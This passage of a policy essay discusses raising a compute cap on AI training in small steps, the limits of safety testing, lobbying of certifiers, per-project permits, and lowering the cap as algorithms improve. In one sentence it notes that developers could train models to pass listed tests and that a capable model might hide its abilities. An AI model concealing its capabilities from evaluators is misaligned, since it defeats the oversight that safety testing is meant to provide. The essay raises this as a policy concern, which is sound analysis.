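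Raising the cap in small steps, rather than all at once, also lets testers gather some evidence about the next step before developers take it. Suppose governments kept a cap at 10^24 for three years and then raised it to 10^26 overnight. Developers could use a hundred times as much compute in their next run, along with any improvements they had found in the meantime, and testers would have no experience with anything in between. If the cap doubled each time instead, it would take seven steps to pass 10^26, with tests at each step.

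That evidence would always be incomplete, however. Tests on a model of 10^24 FLOP can't establish that a model twice the size is safe, only that nothing alarming has appeared so far. Developers could train their models to do well on the listed tests, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do. Somebody also has to certify that the conditions are met. Companies that would otherwise lobby the council over the number would lobby the certifier over the test results, which are more technical and attract less public attention. The steps should therefore be reversible, with the cap returning to its previous level if later tests find a danger, though this would not remove models that developers had already trained.

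A regulator could permit individual projects to exceed the cap instead of raising it for everyone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent proposals, recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" under which development above a compute threshold needs rigorous oversight. The regulator could then judge each developer's security and safety plan, which is impossible under a general cap. But case-by-case permission favors companies with the money and contacts to obtain it, and each approval would add to the pressure to approve the next.

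Any set of steps for raising the cap also has to allow for better algorithms. If methods become three times as efficient in the year before the cap doubles, developers can then achieve what would previously have taken six times the compute allowed under the old cap. To limit the real increase to a factor of two, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Governments would have to present a lower number as a relaxation of the rules, which would be correct but hard to explain.
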